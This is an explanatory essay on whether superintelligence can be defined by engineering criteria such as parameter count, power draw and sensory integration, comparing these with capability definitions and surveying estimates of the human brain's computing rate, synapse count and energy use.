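# Defining superintelligence by parameter count, power draw and sensory integration

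## What an engineering definition of superintelligence is, and what it is for

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a capability criterion. It concerns what a system can do, and people check it with tests, benchmarks or real work. An engineering criterion concerns how people build and supply the system, such as how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it contains, how much electricity it draws or which sensors feed it. An inspector can check an engineering criterion without finding out what the system can do. Nearly all the well-known definitions of superintelligence use capability. Engineering criteria are more common in law and industry statistics, where somebody may have to classify a machine before anyone knows how capable it will be.

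The phrase also has a political use. In September 2026, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described it as President Trump's new label for AI. This use covers AI in general and involves no threshold, so it has little to do with the technical term.

### Definitions by capability

The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His definition doesn't include any hardware requirements, but he did guess what hardware the first such machine would have. He thought it would contain a vast artificial neural network, work in parallel to an extreme degree, and need good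 connections to its "sensorium and motorium", meaning its input and output. He qualified the guess about parallel working, since a machine made of reliable parts might manage without it. He also remarked that low power consumption would be valuable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same separation explicit. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the best human brains at almost everything, from creative scientific work to wisdom and dealing with other people. The definition leaves the implementation open, so a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects and because a single person outperforms them at many things, such as holding a conversation in real time. Much of the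 paper estimates how much computing power a human-level machine would need, but Bostrom used those estimates to forecast a date, and the definition does not depend on them. His later definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", which also leaves the implementation open.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group based mostly at Google DeepMind, give a much more demanding definition in *From AGI to ASI*. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, so systems that are superhuman in one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo, do not count. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated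 experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, perhaps working ten or more times faster. With 20,000 experts, that would be 200,000 person-years against a year or less of machine time.

The definition fixes human tools at the year 2010 because better tools make people more capable, so the standard for "better than humans" would otherwise rise as tools improved. In the extreme case, humans could match any ASI by first building one and then giving it the task.

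For theoretical backing Genewein and colleagues turn to the Legg-Hutter score, which rates an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simple ones. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over every task μ, V is the reward the agent can expect to earn in that task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the task. Each extra bit of program length halves a task's weight. No general procedure can compute K, so nobody can run this test exactly, and Genewein and colleagues do not use it literally. They take from it the idea of a continuum on which AGI and ASI are far apart, even if nobody can mark their exact positions. Their thought experiment is no easier to carry out, because it would require hiring a control group of 20,000 experts for a decade and taking away their smartphones.

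Capability definitions also disagree about whom the machine has to beat. Good names the cleverest individual, Bostrom the best brains, and Genewein and colleagues whole research fields. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets the threshold above the combined ability of large groups of top experts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a similar comparison for AGI. It tests one strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition and one position that rejects yes-or-no verdicts. The claim held only under the family that measures task performance. It did not hold under three others, and under the economic family it could not be decided without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and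 did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may well have changed since, but the reason for the disagreement has not. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions, and the answer largely depends on how those are specified.

### Engineering criteria and their units

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a working example of an engineering definition. It defines an "AI supercomputer" as a system on one contiguous campus, with chips suited to AI work and at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer of the time. To apply the definition, a researcher needs a list of chips and a specification sheet, regardless of what the machine is used for. Similar definitions of advanced AI use a few quantities.

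A parameter is a number in a neural network that training adjusts. A network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with some simple functions in between, and the parameters are the multipliers (weights) and offsets (biases). A layer that takes in 1,000 numbers and puts out 1,000 has a million weights and 1,000 biases, or 1,001,000 parameters. Designers set the count when they choose the architecture, before training starts, and anyone who has the model file can recount it. Some models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, to process a given token (a word or piece of a word), so whoever writes a threshold has to choose between the total and active counts.

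A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s measures hardware speed in FLOP per second. *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It, the definitions article of a draft treaty against superintelligence, puts one NVIDIA H100 chip at 990 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format. By that figure, sixteen H100s would reach about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running at full speed for thirty days, they would perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, though real training runs do not sustain full speed.

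Power and energy differ in the same way. Power is the rate of use, in watts, and energy is the total used, in joules or watt-hours. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on how an AI model did at a set of puzzle games, calculates in a footnote that a human player's brain, running on 20 watts, uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. By the same arithmetic, a site that draws one gigawatt, a billion watts, uses 1.5 million kilowatt-hours in 90 minutes but only about 278 kilowatt-hours in one second. A condition in watts therefore describes the size of the installation, and a definition would need watt-hours to describe the size of the job.

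A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound or touch. Sensory integration means combining several modalities into one representation that guides judgement or action. Even in 1998, Bostrom thought it was easy to supply the inputs, since video cameras, microphones and tactile sensors could already feed a network a steady flow of information about the world. But modalities have no natural unit, so an inspector can count the sensors on a machine only after someone has listed what counts as a separate sense. The inspector must also look inside the system to see whether it combines the inputs.

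### Why people want them

One attraction of an engineering definition is that it can be applied before a system is built, whereas a capability test requires a working model. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists "ex ante clarity" among the qualities of a good regulatory definition, meaning that people should be able to tell whether a model will fall under it, ideally before deployment or even before development. A developer knows the parameter count from the design, can work out training compute from the number of chips and how many weeks it plans to use them, and has to arrange a gigawatt of supply long before the first chip arrives.

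Engineering quantities such as FLOP also have no maximum, whereas a benchmark can no longer distinguish the best systems once they score 100%. This advantage is limited because a fixed threshold still goes out of date. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers" and initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. According to *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, officials had to update it six times within a decade as chips improved. The 1% rule in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* avoids this problem by setting the threshold relative to the leading machine, but a machine can then drop out of the category even though it hasn't changed.

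The third attraction is that a count should come out the same whoever does it and however they set it up. Recent benchmark results show why people care about this, because a model's score changed greatly with the setup. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, but with different harnesses, the software that sits between the model and the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carried forward only the notes Astra chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to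 the next and condensed long histories. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

The two headline figures used different reasoning-effort settings, but that explains almost none of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scores 62.7% under the Standard harness and 98.6% under the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra got 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result under the Standard harness. The site also admitted that its own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that the two figures came from different harnesses. OpenAI had raised the issue in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 13.3%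 or 38.3% on the public games, depending on whether the harness kept its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also show that the harness can change scores substantially.

ARC Prize does not consider either score mistaken. The Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. But a rule that took effect "at 90% on ARC-AGI-3", without naming a harness, would have applied to Astra or not depending on which one was used.

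Astra had the same number of parameters under both harnesses, but it failed many of the games under one and solved nearly all of them under the other. A count that stays constant suits anyone who wants a stable, checkable definition, but the main worry about engineering criteria is that such a count can miss a change in performance this large. The counts also depend partly on convention. Under the draft treaty in *Article II*, for example, an inspector would count FLOP both as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations and as the total in whatever format the developer used, then take the higher figure. Once people agree on a rule like that, two honest inspectors with the same records should get the same number. Benchmarks also need an agreed rule, but it has to cover memory, prompting, tools and budget, and it has to be renewed whenever developers find a better way to run their models.

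### Four uses of a definition

Whether the trade is good depends on what the definition is for. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* distinguishes definitions that help people build AI, study it or regulate it. For superintelligence, it is more useful to separate four purposes, because a mistake that ruins a definition for one purpose can be harmless for another.

To score forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, people need a condition that everybody will agree has or has not been met. It matters less whether the condition captures the essence of intelligence. Small changes of wording can change the forecasts a great deal. In the expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047, while full automation of labour does not reach even odds until 2116. A forecast about parameters or gigawatts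 would be easy to settle, but it would be a forecast about construction that people would be tempted to read as one about minds.

A legal duty has to fall on the right people at the right time. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* takes its main requirements for a legal definition from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. The definition should be neither too broad nor too narrow, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. How broad it can be depends on the duty. If the duty is only to fill in a form, including some harmless systems does little harm, but a ban with the same scope would be hard to defend. A definition that is too narrow is easier to evade. The Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could put such weapons into space without, strictly speaking, placing them in orbit. Schuett (2021), in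 *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, would rather drop the term AI from legal definitions and name the sources of risk, including technical approaches and capabilities.

The draft treaty in *Article II* defines ASI by capability, as an AI with cognitive performance so far above the human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the treaty's working terms are in engineering units such as FLOP and H100-equivalents. The treaty links these terms to the definition with a presumption that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is an attempt to create ASI.

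A company that sets itself a target can use a vague definition, since it can revise the wording whenever it likes, but it needs a target that its staff cannot reach without achieving something. Parameter count is a bad target because engineers can always add parameters that contribute nothing. Once money depends on the label, it also matters who applies it. Aguilera Briones points out that valuations and contractual rights can depend on a declaration that AGI has arrived, and that a company that profits from a particular verdict is not an independent judge of it, even if its criterion is sound.

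Philosophers also use definitions to say what intelligence is. For this purpose, it hardly matters that nobody can carry out the measurement, and the Legg-Hutter score is respectable even though it is uncomputable. But counterexamples matter, so if a shoebox-sized system could outthink every research institute on Earth, a definition by size would be false, however convenient. Engineering criteria are weakest in this role, for the reason Bostrom gives in his remark about cultured brain tissue.

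### A sample definition

The following definition makes a convenient test piece. It is an invention, for use as a worked example, and nobody is known to have proposed it:

> A superintelligence is an AI system that (a) has at least 10^14 parameters, (b) draws at least 1 gigawatt of electrical power, and (c) processes sight, hearing, touch, smell and taste jointly.

A system has to meet all three conditions. The wording is less precise than it looks, because it doesn't specify whether to count total or active parameters, whether power means average or peak draw, whether that power covers the chips alone or the whole site, whether it is measured during training or in use, or what "jointly" means. The definition also has no condition on performance. An untrained network of the right size, wired to five kinds of sensor in a large enough data centre, would arguably qualify even though it could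 do nothing useful. A system that met Genewein and colleagues' standard but worked only with text, images and sound would not qualify.

Searches of the web and preprint archives found no published definition that combines size, power and senses in this way, though some related works share parts of the approach. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) ranks civilisations using only their energy budgets and estimates of how much sustained machine-learning computation those budgets could support. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for individual systems, up to a level called "Superintelligence", but the thresholds are for capability: in each family of tasks, a system must beat a group of experts by a margin such as two standard errors. Qualia Computing's *the biointelligence explosion* (2016) includes a kind of sensory integration in "full-spectrum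 superintelligence", but also includes a unified conscious experience, which no inspector could measure.

The three conditions in the sample come from different sources. The gigawatt comes from the data-centre industry, where companies are already investing on that scale, as Genewein and colleagues note. The five senses are the traditional human ones, and 10^14 is within a factor of ten of common estimates of the number of connections in a human brain.

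## Taking the human brain as the reference point

An engineering threshold for superintelligence needs a starting number, and most people take it from the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence that everybody accepts. The brain has a size, a power draw and, on some assumptions, a computing rate, and a definition can use one of these figures or a multiple of it. If the figure is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, any multiple of it is equally uncertain.

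### Neurons, synapses and watts

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses, called spikes. A synapse is a connection where a spike in one neuron can affect another. Scientific papers usually put the number of neurons in the human brain at 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to a study of four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71, which averaged 86.1 billion neurons with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. With a sample of four, the 95% confidence interval is 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or roughly 73 to 99 billion. Another group applied the same technique to the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67.3 billion, with an interval of roughly 61 to 73 billion. Goriely finds that none of brain weight, sex, age or laboratory practice clearly explains the gap.

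The number of synapses is much less certain. Researchers usually estimate it by multiplying the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. With 10^11 neurons, an average of 1,000 synapses gives a total of 10^14, and an average of 10,000 gives 10^15. Carlsmith (2020) gives the same range in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. According to *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*, a single pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, can form about 30,000 synapses. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. If the sample definition's 10^14 parameters stand for synapses, they are at the bottom of the 10^14 to 10^15 range.

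Of the three measures, power draw is the best known for the human brain. Carlsmith uses 20 watts, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives 15 to 25. A gigawatt would run 50 million brains at 20 watts each, or between 40 and 67 million across the whole range.

### Three estimates of the brain's computing rate

None of these figures measures how much computing the brain does. Estimating that requires deciding which brain activities count as computing and how many machine operations each one equals.

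In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because its job seemed fairly simple and robot-vision programs already did something similar. He estimated that it detects edges or motion at about a million points in each image and handles ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or 10^9, instructions a second. He put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gave 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

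The estimate depends heavily on that last multiplication. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up by neuron count rather than volume and got 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give a multiplier of only 1,000 and an estimate of 10^12.

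The starting figure may also be too low. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than find edges and motion, since it can also anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting, for instance. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, and scaling this up gives 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers, partly because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the job requires. Still, estimates for the brain based on the retina range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on how one describes the retina's work and scales it up.

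Moravec thought chess supported his estimate for the brain. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. That makes about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were about equal. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so this is weak support. Moravec also noted that Deep Blue's general-purpose power was only 10^9 instructions a second. Counting the chess chips raises its rating by a factor of 3,000.

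The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the method to other parts of the brain in 2005. He accepted the retina-based estimate of 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain. Software that located sounds as well as people do needed about 10^11 calculations a second, and the regions that do this contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again suggested about 10^14. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, needed 10^8 calculations a second. That is 10^4 per neuron, or 10^15 for a brain of 10^11 neurons. Kurzweil then adopted 10^16, his best-known estimate, as a more cautious figure for reproducing the brain's functions, adding the last factor of ten as a safety margin without a measurement to support it.

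Kurzweil estimated that emulation, which would copy the brain neuron by neuron, would take 10^19 calculations a second. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections, and supposed that each connection could act once every five milliseconds, or 200 times a second. That comes to about 10^16 events a second, and he allowed 1,000 calculations for each. The weak point is the rate of 200, which assumes that every connection always acts at its maximum rate. Carlsmith thinks an average neuron spikes only 0.1 to 1 times a second. With that rate and Kurzweil's other assumptions unchanged, the estimate falls to between 10^16 and 10^17 calculations a second.

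Carlsmith, who has a background in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and made his own estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast AI progress. His main method counts the signals that pass between neurons. If 10^14 to 10^15 synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which gives the same range for 10^11 neurons.

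This range leaves out anything that a simple model of a neuron misses. Carlsmith assumes that learning fits within the same range and that slower chemical signals add little. Many, but not all, of the experts he consulted found this reasonable, and he warns that those who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. If imitating each neuron took a deep neural network, as one line of research might suggest, the total could reach 10^21 FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, and sees an under 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

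Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to match the brain. He compares this to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying an old one made of steel. An engineer might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough without knowing the minimum. Asking how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to makes little sense until somebody says what the comparison is for. Carlsmith considered four kinds of definition of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" and found problems with all of them. The term "brain-equivalent" needs a definite meaning before it can define a threshold, and so far it has none.

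Other estimates are higher still. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and allows a factor of 10,000 either way for what a human-level AI might need. Moravec's earliest figure, from the 1970s, was 10^12 instructions per second. Instructions and FLOP are not quite the same unit, but that hardly matters when the published figures differ by a factor of up to a billion.

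Even Carlsmith's narrower range would make a definition imprecise. Suppose a rule covered any machine with 10,000 times the computing rate of a human brain. On his figures, the threshold could be anywhere from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP/s, or from about a hundred H100 chips to about a million.

### The forecasts, and what happened when the hardware arrived

Moravec and Kurzweil could tolerate this uncertainty because they were forecasting dates. If computing power per dollar grows exponentially, a large error in the target moves the date only a little. Kurzweil calculated that an estimate for the brain that was too low by a factor of a thousand would delay the date he forecast by about eight years, and one too low by a factor of a billion by about 21. By contrast, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of a thousand covers the wrong machines from the day it takes effect.

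Moravec changed his dates as he changed his estimates. In 1974, with an estimate of 10^12, he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme might build the hardware in about ten years. By the mid-1980s, with 10^13, he expected a $10,000 computer to reach the target by about 2020 or 2030. In 1998, with 10^14, he predicted that the hardware would appear in cheap machines in the 2020s and in home computers before 2030. He expected intelligence to take longer, and in *Rise of the Robots* he gave 2050 as the date by which robots running at 10^14 instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence.

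Kurzweil expected the hardware for a human brain to cost about $1,000 by around 2020, and the software to take roughly another decade. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, summarizes the rest of his timetable. A computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning its conversation would be indistinguishable from a person's. The "singularity", a profound and disruptive change in human capability, would come in about 2045, when the computing hardware built each year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. On Kurzweil's own figures, yearly production would already equal all human intelligence in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts sees no reason for the disruption to wait for a factor of a billion. Any definition that sets a threshold at some multiple of the brain raises the same question, because nothing about the brain determines what the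 multiple should be.

The hardware forecasts have held up fairly well. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed 10^13 operations a second, Moravec's target from the 1980s, but no human-level AI appeared. Moravec's company was then building self-navigating vehicles whose onboard computers ran about 10^9 operations a second, which by his figures was about the brainpower of a guppy.

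By 2020 a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, could perform up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at 4 × 10^17, exceeded Carlsmith's main range. Neural networks of that time could sort photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy, but Carlsmith noted that small, deliberate changes to an image could still make them misclassify it. Today sixteen H100s at full speed exceed 10^16, Kurzweil's hardware standard for a human mind, but they can't do anything without software.

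Moravec's general claim that AI improves as researchers get faster hardware looks right. He thought progress had been slow because, from 1960 to 1990, AI researchers had been limited to computers that ran about a million instructions a second. He expected the software to improve quickly once they had more power, and on the whole it did. Many of his colleagues predicted that human-level machines would take a few centuries, yet within three decades GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, at least with one harness. But his claim is about a whole field over decades, so it is little help in classifying a particular machine.

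The brain figures also cover only the resources needed to run a mind, not those needed to create one. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needed about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A developer could therefore own enough hardware to run a human-level system but be nowhere near able to produce one.

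### Legg's comparison, and a reply to it

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, compares the brain with computer hardware and concludes that human intelligence is nowhere near a natural ceiling. His argument doesn't need an estimate of the brain's total computing rate. Neurons fire 100 to 200 times a second, while chips run at billions of cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at about 30 metres a second, while electronic signals can approach the speed of light. The brain runs on 20 watts, while an AI data centre may draw hundreds of megawatts. Each of these ratios is about ten million.

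This is a strong argument against a ceiling, but a poor guide to how far above the brain a given machine is. A chip that cycles ten million times faster than a neuron does not compute ten million times as much as a brain, because the brain has at least 10^14 synapses working in parallel. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, one H100 roughly matches one brain in computing power, despite being much faster. A machine's higher power draw can even reflect a disadvantage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that computer hardware is about 100,000 times less energy-efficient than the brain, so on their view much of a data centre's electricity makes up for less efficient components.

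Some critics reply that Legg's ratios describe better equipment rather than a different kind of intelligence. They argue that nobody calls a calculator superintelligent for beating everyone at arithmetic. One version of the argument holds that intelligence is a fixed set of ways to cope with incomplete information, limited resources and conflicting demands. Faster hardware helps a system use each of these more effectively, but it can't add a new one. On this view, a result that no human could follow, even with unlimited time and a patient teacher, would be noise.

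This version's weakness is its assumption that there is a fixed set of ways of thinking. Its defenders challenge critics to describe one that the set omits, but failing to imagine one is weak evidence that none exists. Even if the defenders are right, this matters little to the usual definitions of superintelligence, which depend on how well a system performs. A machine that reasoned exactly like a good engineer but did a century's work in a week would still far outperform any engineer. People who had to compete with it or check its work wouldn't have unlimited time.

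The reply supports engineering criteria more than Legg's argument does. If superintelligence were just ordinary intelligence with better equipment, listing the equipment would be a sensible way to measure it. But this would work only for a machine that already had ordinary intelligence, which an inspector can't establish by counting chips.

### Elephants and whales

Other animals offer a test of brain equivalence because their brains have the same kinds of parts as human brains, and people already have some idea of what the animals can do. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted the cells in the brain of one adult male African elephant. It weighed about 4.6 kilograms and contained 257 billion neurons, both roughly three times the human average. A rule that set the human level at 86 billion neurons would therefore classify this elephant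 as superhuman.

The cerebellum held 97.5% of those neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the elephant may need them to control its trunk or to process very low-pitched sounds. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain usually associated with reasoning and planning, weighed twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in humans. They conclude that superior cognitive ability correlates with the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain.

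They may well be right, but the same team had earlier proposed counting the neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together, and by that measure elephants rank far above humans. Other proxies have failed too. The ratio of an animal's brain mass to the mass expected for its body size puts humans first, as people think it should, but it also puts capuchin monkeys above the great apes, whose behaviour is more flexible. Researchers can reject these measures because they already have a view about which animals are cleverer. Nobody knows in advance how clever a new kind of machine is, which is why people wanted a proxy.

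Counting only cortical neurons seems to separate the average human from whales as well, but perhaps not every human. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives humans 12 to 16 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, and gives large-brained species such as whales and elephants 6 to 11 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* collects three studies of the human cortex, in which individuals range from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, 10 to 25 billion and 14.7 to 32 billion. The methods differ, so comparisons are rough, but the lowest human counts are below the highest figure for whales and elephants. A threshold at the human average would exclude many people, and one low enough to include everyone might also include some whales.

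### Simulations at the scale of a human brain

Running a network as large as the human brain would be the clearest test of whether size alone is enough to reproduce what the brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations on large clusters of graphics chips (GPUs) that approach this scale, but classes them as feasibility studies with simplified assumptions about how neurons work. The simulations showed that present hardware can handle a network of nearly that size, which is a much smaller achievement than reproducing what a human brain does.

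Much of the difficulty is lack of data. Researchers have finished whole-brain wiring diagrams only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies, so anyone who builds a human-scale model has to assume most of the individual connections. No one has recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to produce the same outputs. A network as big as a brain can fail to meet either standard. They illustrate the difference between the two with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might imitate the writer convincingly but would probably invent an answer if asked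 about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions.

These projects also cast doubt on FLOP/s as the unit for brain equivalence. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the speed of the links between chips, no longer raw processing power. Carlsmith recounts that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran into the memory limit in an earlier simulation. Storing the strengths of all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which Izhikevich did not have, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. A computer could exceed most estimates of the brain's computing rate and still lack the memory to hold a network of the brain's size.

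Hardware is no obstacle to simulating the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. At Carlsmith's most generous allowance of a million FLOP/s per neuron, the simulation would need about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, less than Moravec's estimate for a single human retina. Researchers have also had a map of the worm's neural connections since 1986. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith wrote that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues reported models that reproduced specific behaviours.

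## Setting a threshold in parameters

The sample definition's first condition, at least 10^14 parameters, comes from comparing a network's parameters to a brain's synapses. A trained network stores what it has learned in its parameters. Learning in an animal strengthens or weakens its synapses, and neuroscientists think much of its memory lies in those strengths. The human brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so according to this argument, a network needs at least 10^14 parameters to hold as much as a human brain.

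In *Hostages*, an essay on the future of mathematics, Mordecki (2026) compares the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses with the 10^11 to 10^12 parameters of the largest current networks, but admits that such comparisons are crude. On those figures, the brain has between 100 and 10,000 times as many synapses as the largest networks have parameters.

### "Brain-scale" machines

In an August 2021 press release, the chip company Cerebras (2021) announced what it called the first "brain-scale" AI system. The company put the brain at 100 trillion synapses, described parameters as "synapse equivalents", and claimed that one of its machines, about the size of a dorm-room refrigerator, could support a model with 120 trillion parameters. The machine would keep the parameters in a separate memory of up to 2.4 petabytes and stream them to the processor as needed. That is 20 bytes per parameter. A 16-bit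 number takes up only two bytes, but training usually requires several extra numbers for each parameter.

Cerebras claimed that its hardware could hold a model of that size, but did not report training one. A customer could have met the sample definition's first condition by filling the memory with random numbers.

The fullest recent version of the argument comes from Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*. These applied physicists and engineers propose building trained networks directly into hardware, for instance as a block of finely patterned glass that computes as light passes through it. They want to run models far larger than today's, partly because of a comparison with the brain. They start from 10^14 synapses, add that real neurons behave in much more complex ways than artificial ones, and think it reasonable to hypothesise that human-level intelligence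 needs 10^15 parameters, or perhaps 10^18 or 10^21. They also write that they don't know whether future AI will need such large models. Their other reasons are that people tend to use whatever computing capacity they can get, and that the same hardware would make smaller models cheaper to run. These reasons may justify research into new hardware, but the parameter estimates span a factor of a million, so they are little help in setting a single threshold.

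Wright and colleagues estimate that 10^18 parameters at eight bits each would fill an exabyte, or about 250 square metres of today's densest flash memory, and that reading them all once at a terabit per second would take about 90 days. By the same arithmetic, 10^14 parameters would fit on flash memory covering less than half a sheet of A4 paper, and reading them would take about 13 minutes. Storage is therefore no real obstacle to reaching the sample threshold. Training is much harder. Wright and colleagues consider it extremely expensive even at 10^12 parameters, and their hardware would reduce only the cost of running a model.

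### Bits per synapse and bits per parameter

The argument assumes that one parameter can stand in for one synapse, and researchers have estimated how much information each can hold. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, studied electron-microscope reconstructions of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps to form new memories. A synapse's size there is closely correlated with its strength. In a few places, one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals and should have ended up the same size, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

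The paired synapses were nearly identical in size, with a typical variation of about 8%, although sizes across the whole sample varied by a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range allows about 26 distinguishable strengths. Since log₂(26) is about 4.7, each synapse could store 4.7 bits. "Distinguishable" here means that an ideal observer would be right 69% of the time, and a stricter standard of 76% lowers the estimate only to 4.5 bits. The small sample is more of a concern, since the main comparison used just 17 pairs.

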